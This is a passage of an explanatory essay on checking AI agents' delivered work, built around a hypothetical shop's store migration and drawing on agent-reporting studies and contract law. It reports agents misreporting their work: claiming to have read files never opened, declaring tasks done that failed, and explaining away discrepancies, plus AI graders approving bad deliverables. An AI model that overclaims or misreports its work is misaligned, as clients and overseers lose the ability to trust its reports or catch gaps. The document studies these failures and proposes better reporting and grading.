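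Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that one model refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded everything the agents' tools returned and counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared there. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent.

Another AI model then compared each of those 774 final reports with the list of files the agent had and had not opened, and sorted the reports into three groups. The researchers had also planted one to four serious defects in each set of files to see what the agents missed.

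| Outcome | What the agent told the user | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file opened | (not sorted) | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | It had not covered everything | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | Nothing about the gap, but no explicit claim to have read everything | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | It had read files in full, including some it never opened | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues class both omissions and overclaims as "misleading". Of the incomplete runs, 80.4 percent had misleading reports, ranging from 59 percent for the best model to 96 percent for the worst. The sorting was fairly stable. When the judging model repeated the sorting eight times, 91 percent of the reports got the same label every time. Most of the changes were between overclaim and omission, which do not affect the 80.4 percent figure.

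In the most extreme published example, an agent opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. An agent in the omission group wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software. That was true, but compiling a module doesn't involve reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. The prompt had asked about scope, so this is closer to a half-truth than to silence. An agent in the admission group reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its account.

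Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Finding a defect depended on what the agent had read. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tools' output, and 2 percent of the time when it had not. An overclaim is harmful because it gives the client no warning. A client who believes that all 240 proofs passed will probably sign off instead of having the 113 unread ones read.

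These rates do not apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. Newer models have also come out since. The shop's closest parallel is the 2,000 listings, a long, repetitive job in which a skipped item is easy to overlook.

### Reports from real work

A study of real work found a smaller but still large share of false reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained more than one.

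To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. The claims fell into four categories, with some in more than one:

- Overstated success (69.3 percent): the agent reported a job as complete, or a feature as working, when it was not.
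- Misreported observations (13.3 percent): the agent gave a wrong count, a wrong test result or an action it had not taken.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4 percent): the agent presented a guess about a cause as established, or stated a rule that was wrong.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3 percent): the agent had real evidence, but it concerned a different file, feature or version.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to resolve conflicts between a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a software project) and other changes. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded its work to the main copy of the project, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried again under a different name, but nothing changed. It then worked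 out that it had been using the wrong copy, uploaded the work to the right one and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

All of the agent's work in that case was real, and the tests did pass. But the work went to the wrong place, so its quality didn't help the person who was supposed to receive it.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these exchanges, against 18 percent in a comparison sample.

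Yang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI model that checks each claim in a report against the agent's records, using the four categories as a guide. About 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, and it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, the figures were 79 and 60 percent. The detector is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but it misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. The researchers also warn that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

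Complaints from users give another view of the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. In 22.58 percent of these the agent had misreported its own work. From February 2025 to April 2026 the overall rate of such breakdowns fell, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Where the conversation showed a problem being fixed, the agent had corrected itself unprompted only 3 percent of the time. (This is not fully independent evidence, because Yang and colleagues drew their 339 claims from complaints in this collection.)

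The complaints include only cases that a developer noticed and objected to, so they cannot show how often agents misreport. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found signs that unnoticed false reports could be common. They collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, of which 679 concerned an agent misreporting what it had done. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. They then surveyed 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure. The users rated misreporting as more serious and harder to notice than average, though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ratings are rough. Users often said they would deal with misreporting by checking the agent's work by hand, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

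### Why the claims go wrong

One suspected cause is training. Developers train agents partly by having a grader score their attempts, and a grader that relies on the final report cannot distinguish a finished job from a convincing description of one. It may even score an agent lower for reporting a gap in its work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

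OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. The training may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to tasks that are possible but long.

Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the grader being fooled. If most training tasks are short, an agent that claims to have finished usually has, so it never learns the difference between finishing a job and reporting it finished. The difference would show only after training, on jobs that take much more effort to finish than to report as finished.

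Many false claims follow a genuine check that the agent misread. In an experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents reported 21 of 23 failed file transfers as done, and had looked at some evidence first in 20 of those cases. In a case collected by Yang and colleagues, a developer was told that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described the version that had been running before the fix. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found that agents could report the facts correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In another of Gao's experiments, all 122 verdicts were right, but 16 responses misreported facts.

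Agents sometimes notice a problem and explain it away. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined the 45 tasks that one agent failed on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4. The agent had written a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement. In three cases it had seen a discrepancy and blamed something outside its own work, and the benchmark's tests then caught that same discrepancy. Nothing in the reports would have warned a client which jobs had failed. The study looked only at failures, so it does not show how many of the agent's reports were false overall.

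Information can also go missing when an agent divides a job among subagents, which are other agents that each do a part and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews with six models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the agents found more of the planted defects, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The number of incomplete reviews that misled the user also fell, from about 276 to 183, but their share of all incomplete reviews rose from 81 to 94 percent. One possible reason for the rise is that the main agent did not know what its subagents had skipped, but the experiment did not test that.

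None of this evidence shows that agents intend to deceive. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a report that contradicts information the agent already had, regardless of intent. This is close to the legal test of what somebody should have known.

### The honest partial delivery

Suppose in version A the agent had written, "1,940 of the 2,000 listings have their photographs. The other 60 do not, and a list is attached." The store would be the same, but the shop could keep the old pages for those 60 products, or ask for the repair before Friday evening. The same work is therefore worth more to the client when the agent reports what is missing than when it falsely says the job is complete.

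Agents' admissions of failure also seem more reliable than their claims of completion. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents, and compared 61 of their final reports with the records. Nine reports contained claims that the records contradicted, and all nine were claims of completion. No report that admitted partial failure was false.

An honest report may differ from a false one by only a word or two. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a customer has paid off a loan and the bank must release its lien, or legal claim, on the customer's property. One agent told the customer that the lien "is being released", and another that it "has been released", when each had only asked a colleague's department to release it. The benchmark accepts the first wording because it accurately describes work in progress, and counts the second as an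 unsupported claim.

A grading scheme that gives one overall score can easily reward the wrong report. Suppose it gives 1 point for a finished job and *h* points for an honest partial one. An agent that falsely claims to have finished gets the full point if the grader misses the falsehood, and *f* points if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a proportion *p* of false claims, the false claim earns 1 − *p* + *pf* on average, so honesty earns more only if

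*h* > 1 − *p* + *pf*.

If the scheme scores a caught false claim like any other partial delivery, then *f* equals *h*. Unless the grader catches every false claim, the condition then reduces to *h* > 1, which no unfinished job can meet. A caught false claim therefore has to score lower than an honest report. If it scores zero, the honest report has to score more than 0.13 when the grader catches 87 percent of false claims, as Yang and colleagues' detector does, and more than 0.40 when it catches 60 percent. Those catch rates could fall in training, since agents may learn to write false reports that the detector misses.

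Scoring the work and the report separately is simpler, and Yang and colleagues recommend it. They propose testing a scoring scheme on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. The work should get the same score each time, and only the accurate report should score well. Without the hedged report, the test could miss a scheme that gives full marks for honesty to an agent that claims nothing.

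Contract law similarly separates whether the work is complete from whether the provider reported it honestly. A provider that admits to the 60 missing photographs is still in breach and still owes the shop for the $300 repair, just as if it had kept quiet. But its honesty avoids a claim for misrepresentation, and courts consider good faith when they decide whether a breach is material.

Good faith requires diligence as well as honesty. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* includes "lack of diligence and slacking off" among its examples of bad faith. An agent that opens one of 240 proofs and says so has been honest but has hardly tried. A good score for the agent's report should therefore not make up for work the agent could have done but skipped, which is another reason to keep the scores separate.

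The comparison with good faith has limits. A court may have to decide what a person believed, while a grader can compare the report with the record. A grader can also require more openness than contract law, which does not generally require a provider to volunteer every shortfall. An agent can easily list the files it did not open, whereas the client would have to repeat much of the review to find them.

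### What a handover report should contain

A handover report should cover each requirement in the brief, including those the agent did not meet. Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim of success identify the exact version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. They offer this as a proposal and have not tested whether it changes what readers do. Part of the shop's report for version A might look like this:

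| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 listings are public | Done | Log of a script that loaded all 2,000 pages on Friday at 3:10 p.m. |
| Every photograph matches the export file | Not done: 60 listings have none | Results of the comparison, with the 60 product numbers |
| The checkout accepts cards | Works in test mode; no real card tried | Receipt for the test purchase |
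| Old web addresses lead to the new pages | Requested from the hosting company, not confirmed | Copy of the request |

The status column should have more options than "done" and "not done". The checkout probably works, but the agent has tried it only in test mode, so marking it "done" would repeat the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' collection. The report should also list any changes the agent made without being asked, and anything the shop now has to do, such as approve a purchase with a real card. If subagents did some of the work, the report should identify which parts the main agent checked itself.

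The evidence should be something the shop can open without asking the agent, such as a log, a receipt or a list of product numbers. The agent's own description of its check is only another claim. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "All clean" after running a program that looks for faults in code, but it had kept only the line showing that the program had checked 236 files. If the agent had put that line next to its claim, the user could have seen that the line showed only that the check had finished, not that the code was clean.

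The shop can require an accurate report as part of the deliverable. A false entry would then itself be a breach of contract, and the shop would not have to prove that anyone at the provider knew it was false.

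## Checking the delivered work

The shop now has a new store and a handover report, and somebody has to decide whether the store meets the 12 requirements. A grader can approve defective work (a false pass) or reject work that meets the criteria (a false rejection). A grader that rarely makes one of these errors may often make the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how useful the grader is.

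### Someone other than the worker

Building contracts have long kept builders from certifying their own work. Typically the client pays in stages, making each payment only after an architect or engineer certifies how much work the builder has properly done. The client doesn't certify the work either, since a client could save money by withholding the certificate.

An architect is not perfectly neutral, because the client usually chooses and pays the architect, so English courts have required architects to act fairly. In *Hickman v Roberts* (1913), an architect told the builders that he could not issue a certificate against his clients' instructions, whatever his own opinion was. The House of Lords held that the clients could not use the missing certificate as a defense. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), an architect had certified payments for defective work. The builder later became insolvent,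 so the client sued the architect. The House of Lords held that an architect must act fairly toward both sides and can be liable to the client for careless certificates.

Courts differ on what to do when a certificate is wrong. If the contract makes a certificate final, most American courts will set it aside only for fraud, bad faith or a gross mistake. New York courts have been more favorable to builders. In *Nolan v. Whitney* (1882), a mason who had substantially performed recovered his last payment even though the architect had unreasonably refused to certify it. Certificates for payments during the job are usually less final. Under the American Institute of Architects' standard form, they do not count as acceptance of work that departs from the contract.

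People who build agents have developed similar arrangements. Orzechowski and colleagues have the agent do the task and a separate program decide whether it is complete. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard for paying AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, an evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid.

Suppose the shop's provider has a second agent check the first one's listings. This measures the work better, because the second agent has no report of its own to defend. It changes little legally, because both agents work for the provider and the shop still has only the provider's word. Two agents built on the same model may also overlook the same faults. Unlike an architect, who can be sued for certifying bad work, a checking agent risks nothing, so the shop has to rely on evidence of how often the checker is right.

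### Automatic tests

A test program is usually the cheapest grader, and it can check every item instead of a sample, but it is hard to know how much a pass means. An experiment from March 2026 measured this on SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro with 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Four programmers who maintain three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's main code. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

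The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Most of their disagreement with the original reviewers concerned finishing details, since they judged the human changes to be, on average, 90 percent of the way to a merge. The researchers treated 68 percent as the practical ceiling and scored models relative to it, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50 percent.

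Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, compared with about 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers refused changes for three main reasons. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other changes fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without fixing the problem at all. How common each reason was depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes that failed to fix the problem than its predecessor did, while GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

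Whether a pass was false depends on what the parties agreed. If the client asked only for a working fix, clumsy code that works meets the criteria, and refusing it is a false rejection. If the client asked for code that is ready to merge, tests that pass the same clumsy code have given a false pass. Passing a change that doesn't fix the problem is a false pass under either agreement.

The tests seldom rejected valid work. The maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found valid work in only one. On this benchmark, a failing result was much more reliable than a passing one. Other benchmarks differ. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many tests that reject working programs.

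Agents may be able to write acceptable code despite the gap. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer normally revises a change after the reviewer comments on it. The researchers expected better instructions to fix many of the quality complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but they were told to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the experiment was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The gap showed some sign of widening over time, but that trend mostly vanished when the researchers looked only at the best model of each period.

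Some newer benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0, directly measure whether a change is good enough for maintainers to merge into a real project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 when Anthropic launched it, at 49.1 percent.

The shop's script for comparing photographs is a good test because it checks everything the requirement covers. It would not show that the agent's import program is unreadable. If the shop's own programmer has to maintain that program, the contract needs to require readable code and have a person check it.

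### A reasonable client

When a script can't check the work, a grader can ask whether a client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that applies this test to 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, floor plans and web games. Each project comes with a brief, input files and the deliverable a paid professional produced. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9 hours.

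Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy the items on the list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. So they had reviewers judge the work as a whole. A reviewer reads the brief, opens the files, compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's and gives one of three scores, with a written reason:

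1. The work is worse than the professional's, to the point that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three people review each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. A review takes 11.4 minutes on average. The benchmark's main result, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3.

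The question resembles the reasonable-person test that Judge Posner applied to the factory siding, but it is stricter in one respect. A court decides whether the work is what the contract promised. The index's reviewers also judge whether it is as good as what another professional made, though adequate work fulfills a contract even if a competitor would have done better. There is also no actual client, so the reviewers are told to imagine one. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that little is known about what keeps them from judging by superficial features.

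The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time. Nearly every project failed, though, and two reviewers who each approved 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time. The figure shows that people recognize an obvious failure, but it is weak evidence of agreement on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. When reviewers had to choose the better of two AI deliverables or call a tie, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

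In 2025 many of the failures were obvious. In about 400 evaluations, 45.6 percent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7 percent were incomplete, 17.6 percent had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8 percent were inconsistent, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next; some had several of these faults. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. A script could catch a video that short, or an empty file, before a person reviewed the project, but only a person could be relied on to notice that a drawing looked like a child's.

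Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, chance could move the July score by about 5 points either way, far less than the rise.

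The improvement came only partly from better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Someone comparing models should care which change helped most, though a client who only wants a usable floor plan need not. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 percent, a reasonable client would still reject more than half of the deliverables.

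An average rubric score can make work look much closer to acceptable than it is. The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two strongest available, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

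#### Preferring is not accepting

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI deliverables with human ones on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. Experts in each occupation pick the better deliverable or call a tie, without knowing which is which. In February 2026 the top model won or tied 74 percent of the time, according to Brand and Burnham, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 percent. Most of that difference probably comes from the tasks, since the index has longer projects and far more video, sound and 3D work.

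The blind comparison prevents experts from favoring people over machines, whereas reviewers for the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the professional's. But a preference for one deliverable doesn't show whether the work is done, because both may be unusable or both may be good.

Models can even rank differently on the two questions. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, scores models by head-to-head comparison and by how many written requirements they meet. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the comparison, 1,800 points to 1,785, although Fable 5.2 met the requirements more often. A comparison could help the shop choose between two providers, but the shop couldn't use it to decide whether it has to pay the one it hired.

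### An AI grader

Having three people review every project is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an automated judge, which was also an AI agent. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work of the agent under review. The researchers calibrated the judge on four older models by setting one threshold so that it approved about 3.3 percent of their work, the share that people had accepted. They then used the same judge on two newer models.

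| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Those percentages mean that, out of 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's and the judge accepted 43. For Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 and the judge accepted 45. If the people were right, at least 28 of the judge's approvals for GPT-5.5 and at least 25 for Opus 4.8 were wrong, so a client who relied on the judge would have accepted more bad work than good from either model.

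The judge still put the models in nearly the same order as the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer can therefore use such a judge to check whether a new version is better than the last, but a client cannot use it to decide whether a particular floor plan is finished.

According to the Center for AI Safety, inspecting this kind of work takes the same skills as producing it. A reviewer has to open a 3D model in the right program, turn it around and look for mistakes, and agents are still weak at operating such software. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the model would see that the picture did not come from it, but a judge that can't reliably operate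 the software will see only the picture.

The adjustment on older models could not fix this. It made the judge approve the right amount of work, which is easy when almost all of the work is bad, but it didn't show that the judge approved the right projects. Newer models produce work that looks better, so a judge that relies on appearance will approve more of it.

AI graders do better when the questions are narrower. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, uses an AI model to check each answer against a rubric of separate facts, such as the correct figure for a valuation. Brand and Burnham consider this approach reasonable because the rubrics are fairly objective. On GDPval's more open tasks, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI does not regard it as a full substitute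 for expert graders.

An AI grader could reasonably check whether each of the shop's product descriptions kept its sizes and materials. If the grader is asked only whether the home page looks professional, it might well approve a page whose buttons don't work.

### The state of the world

When the job is to change something, such as moving a file or opening a store, a grader can check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's report. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this on a live data service that spreads files over independently run storage sites. Changes take time to travel between the sites, so a command can succeed long before the file arrives. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to a named site, or delete a file from every site, within 30 seconds.

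Before each task, an operator filled in what the researchers call a completion contract. It has five elements:

- a condition that a program can check, such as "the file's size at site B equals its original size"
- the time the task starts
- the deadline
- the party that has to meet the condition, in this study the agent
- a recovery policy for when the condition is not met.

This is a contract only by analogy, but as with the architect's certificate, the worker neither writes the condition nor decides whether it holds. A separate program checked the storage sites every three seconds until the deadline, and the agent never saw the results. The program could return "fulfilled", "violated" or, when it could not read enough to decide, "not determined". A file that arrived late counted as a violation.

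The researchers then asked how often simpler checks would have reached a different verdict. They compared five:

- *Self-report* accepts the task if the agent reports it complete.
- *Monitoring* accepts it unless a command fails or the service raises an alarm.
- *A transcript judge* is an AI model that reads the agent's actions and final answer, but cannot look at the storage sites.
- *One look* reads the state of the service once, when the agent reports.
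- *Watching until the deadline* is the completion contract's own method.

Each cell in the first two columns of results below covers 56 ordinary copying tasks, of which 23 failed and 33 succeeded. For the third column, the researchers delayed the transfers by 35 seconds so that all 56 would miss the deadline even though nothing appeared to be wrong. The last column covers the 16 of 56 deletions that failed.

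| Check | False passes, copying (of 23) | False rejections, copying (of 33) | False passes, delayed copying (of 56) | False passes, deletion (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 (91%) | 9 (27%) | 37 (66%) | 12 (75%) |
| Monitoring | 14 (61%) | 1 (3%) | 47 (84%) | 11 (69%) |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 (61%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| One look | 1 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 9 (56%) |
| Watching until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

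The zeros in the bottom row are true by definition, because the researchers scored the other methods against this one's verdicts. They don't show that watching until the deadline always gives the right verdict.

Monitoring did worst when the transfers were slow. It can show that the service is healthy and that each command went through, but not that the file has arrived. A provider's log of successful uploads gives the shop the same kind of evidence.

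The transcript judge had a low rate of false passes, but on deletion it approved nothing, including the 40 deletions that had succeeded. In most of those cases it returned no definite verdict, which is reasonable for a judge that had only a record of actions and could not see the files. A grader that approves nothing never makes a false pass, so a low false-pass rate has to be read alongside the rate at which the grader fails to approve successful work. The Remote Labor Index's judge, which saw attractive deliverables, made the opposite error and approved too many.

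A single check was nearly perfect at verifying copying but poor at verifying deletion, possibly because a deleted file can vanish from the listing while some site still holds its data. The shop could have a similar problem if the new pages load their photographs from the old store's server. Every page would pass on Friday, but the photographs would disappear when the shop closes the old store on Monday. The check has to test what the shop needs, which is for the new store to work without the old one.

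The researchers also ran 112 copying tasks in which the agent's report went out only after the checking program confirmed the result. The program confirmed 109, some after a second attempt, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three were openly marked unverified. For the two models with billing records, checking and repeated attempts added 5 to 17 percent to the cost of running the model.

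Those results come from one data service, two simple tasks and one kind of artificial fault, which the researchers applied only to copying. The program compared file sizes, not contents, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. The study did not test agents that try to fool the checker. The method also needs a condition that a program can check, so it can't help with the bathroom pictures. The results also depend on the deadline. On the ordinary copying tasks, 4 files arrived after the 30-second limit, but 22 would have been late under a 20-second one.

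### Choosing a check by the cost of its errors

A client who can look directly at the result should do so. Otherwise the best check depends on which error is more expensive. If *d* is the share of deliverables that are defective, *p* the rate of false passes among the defective ones and *r* the rate of false rejections among the good ones, then the errors cost, on average per deliverable,

*dpL* + (1 − *d*)*rR*,

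where *L* is the loss from a false pass and *R* the loss from a false rejection.

On the 56 ordinary copying tasks, monitoring made 14 false passes and one false rejection, while the transcript judge made 20 false rejections and no false passes. If each false pass loses a file, at a cost of $100, and each false rejection leads to a needless second look, at a cost of $10, monitoring's errors cost $1,410 and the judge's cost $200. If the two amounts are swapped, monitoring's errors cost $240 and the judge's cost $2,000.

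The formula also shows why a check can become unsuitable as agents improve. When nearly all deliverables are bad, false rejections hardly matter because there is little good work to reject. The best agent now produces acceptable work on about two projects in five, so a needlessly strict reviewer rejects a significant amount of good work.

The consequences of a false rejection depend on whether there is a contract. Under a contract, a shop that rejects a store meeting all 12 requirements is in breach and may owe the provider the price or damages. In a benchmark, a false rejection only makes the score too low. If a developer uses the grader to train the agent, false rejections and false acceptances also reinforce the wrong behavior.

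A client can also use checks in sequence. On SWE-bench Verified, failed tests were reliable but passed tests were not, so failing is a good reason to send work back, but passing is a poor reason to pay for it. On copying tasks, the transcript judge's approvals were reliable but its refusals were not, so a client could let such a judge approve the easy cases and have a person look at everything it refuses. Requiring work to pass two checks reduces false passes, but it adds the second check's false rejections to those of the first.

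For the shop, the choice might look like this:

| Requirement | The more expensive error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every listing has its photographs | Neither is very costly, since the repair is $300 | Script that loads all 2,000 pages |
| The checkout accepts cards | False pass, because sales stop | Purchase with a real card, and another after the old store closes |
| The home page looks professional | False rejection, if the provider can sue for its price | Two or three people who judge as a reasonable shop owner would |
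| The shop's programmer can maintain the import program | False pass, because the trouble appears months later | Automatic tests first, then the programmer's review |

A person who spends 20 seconds on each listing needs 11 hours to check all 2,000, which could easily cost more than the $300 repair. Checking a random 50 takes 17 minutes, but if 60 listings lack photographs, there is a 21 percent chance that none of them is in the sample. With a random 100, that chance falls to 4 percent. The script checks every listing, and the shop can run it again after every repair for almost nothing.

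## How much defect is too much

In version A, the shop's script has found 60 listings without photographs. In version B, its test purchase has failed because the new checkout doesn't accept cards. The provider has broken its promise in both versions, and the shop needs to know whether it can reject the store and keep its $6,000, or must pay and claim compensation for the fault. American law is strict about goods and more forgiving about buildings and services, and the reasons for that difference help decide how strict to be with an AI agent's work.

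### Perfect tender

Buyers of goods have the stronger position. *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*, section 2-601 of the UCC as published by the New York State Senate, lets a buyer reject everything, accept everything, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest if the goods or their delivery "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". A commercial unit is whatever the trade treats as a single whole, such as a machine or a suite of furniture. If a printer promised the shop 2,000 framed photographs and 60 arrived cracked, the shop could send back all 2,000, or keep the good ones and return the 60.

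The rule is older than the UCC. In 1926 Judge Learned Hand wrote that commercial contracts had "no room" for substantial performance. Modern law is less strict than that. The contract can limit the buyer to repair or replacement, the seller often has a right to correct the fault, and a looser rule covers deliveries in installments. The buyer must also act in good faith. According to *Standards of Contract Performance*, a buyer who has found a better price elsewhere cannot use a trivial defect to escape the contract. That limit is hard to enforce because a buyer who can point to a real defect has little reason to mention the better price.

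### The wrong pipe

The best-known case on substantial performance is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, a 1921 decision of New York's highest court reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*. Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent at a cost of just over $77,000. The contract required pipe "of Reading manufacture". Kent moved in during June 1914, and the following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. Most of it was inside the walls by then, so replacing it meant demolishing large parts of the house. His architect ordered the replacement anyway. The builders refused, and Kent withheld the last $3,483.46, about 4.5 percent of the cost.

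The trial judge excluded evidence that the other pipe was just as good and directed a verdict for Kent. The high court ruled for the builders by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that they had broken their promise, since nobody fulfills a contract by doing less than it requires. But the contract did not specify whether Kent's duty to pay depended on perfect compliance, so Cardozo asked what reasonable parties would have intended. He would not presume that they meant the builders to lose their payment over a small, innocent mistake. The builders could still have lost it for a serious departure from the same specification.

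Cardozo wanted courts to judge whether a defect is serious or trivial by weighing the purpose of the requirement, the client's wishes, the builder's excuse and the harshness of insisting on the exact words. He offered no formula for doing this. Builders have no general license to install whatever they consider "just as good", and they cannot expect leniency if they depart from the contract willfully. The parties can also make every detail a condition of payment if they do so clearly.

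Judge McLaughlin's dissent is more persuasive than summaries of the case usually suggest. At most 1,000 of the house's 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe came from Reading. The builders' superintendent had pointed out the requirement to the plumbing foreman, and they checked the first delivery together, but nobody checked the later ones. McLaughlin thought neglect on that scale was as bad as intent. He also thought Kent's reasons were irrelevant, because a client who asks for a particular pipe is entitled to it even if the choice is a whim.

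Kent asked the court to reconsider because the contract also required the builders to replace defective work. The court refused. Its short opinion, published as Counsel Stack's *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), treated the promise to replace like the promise to install. When the defect is trivial and innocent, breaking either promise leads only to damages. A clause saying "the provider will fix all defects" may therefore give the shop less power to withhold payment than it expects.

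An AI agent can easily make a similar substitution. If the shop's contract names one payment service and the agent connects another with the same fees and features, the shop has lost little. But the agent's records may show that it read the requirement and decided the other service was better. A person who did that would have willfully departed from the contract. It is unsettled whether the provider has done so if nobody there knew of the choice. A provider that saw the substitution and said nothing would be in a much weaker position.

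### What makes a breach material

Courts now often start from section 241 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which lists five circumstances that bear on whether a breach is material. The New Jersey Courts reproduce the list in a model instruction for juries. Applied to the shop, the five look like this:

| Circumstance | Version A: 60 photographs missing | Version B: no card payments |
|---|---|---|
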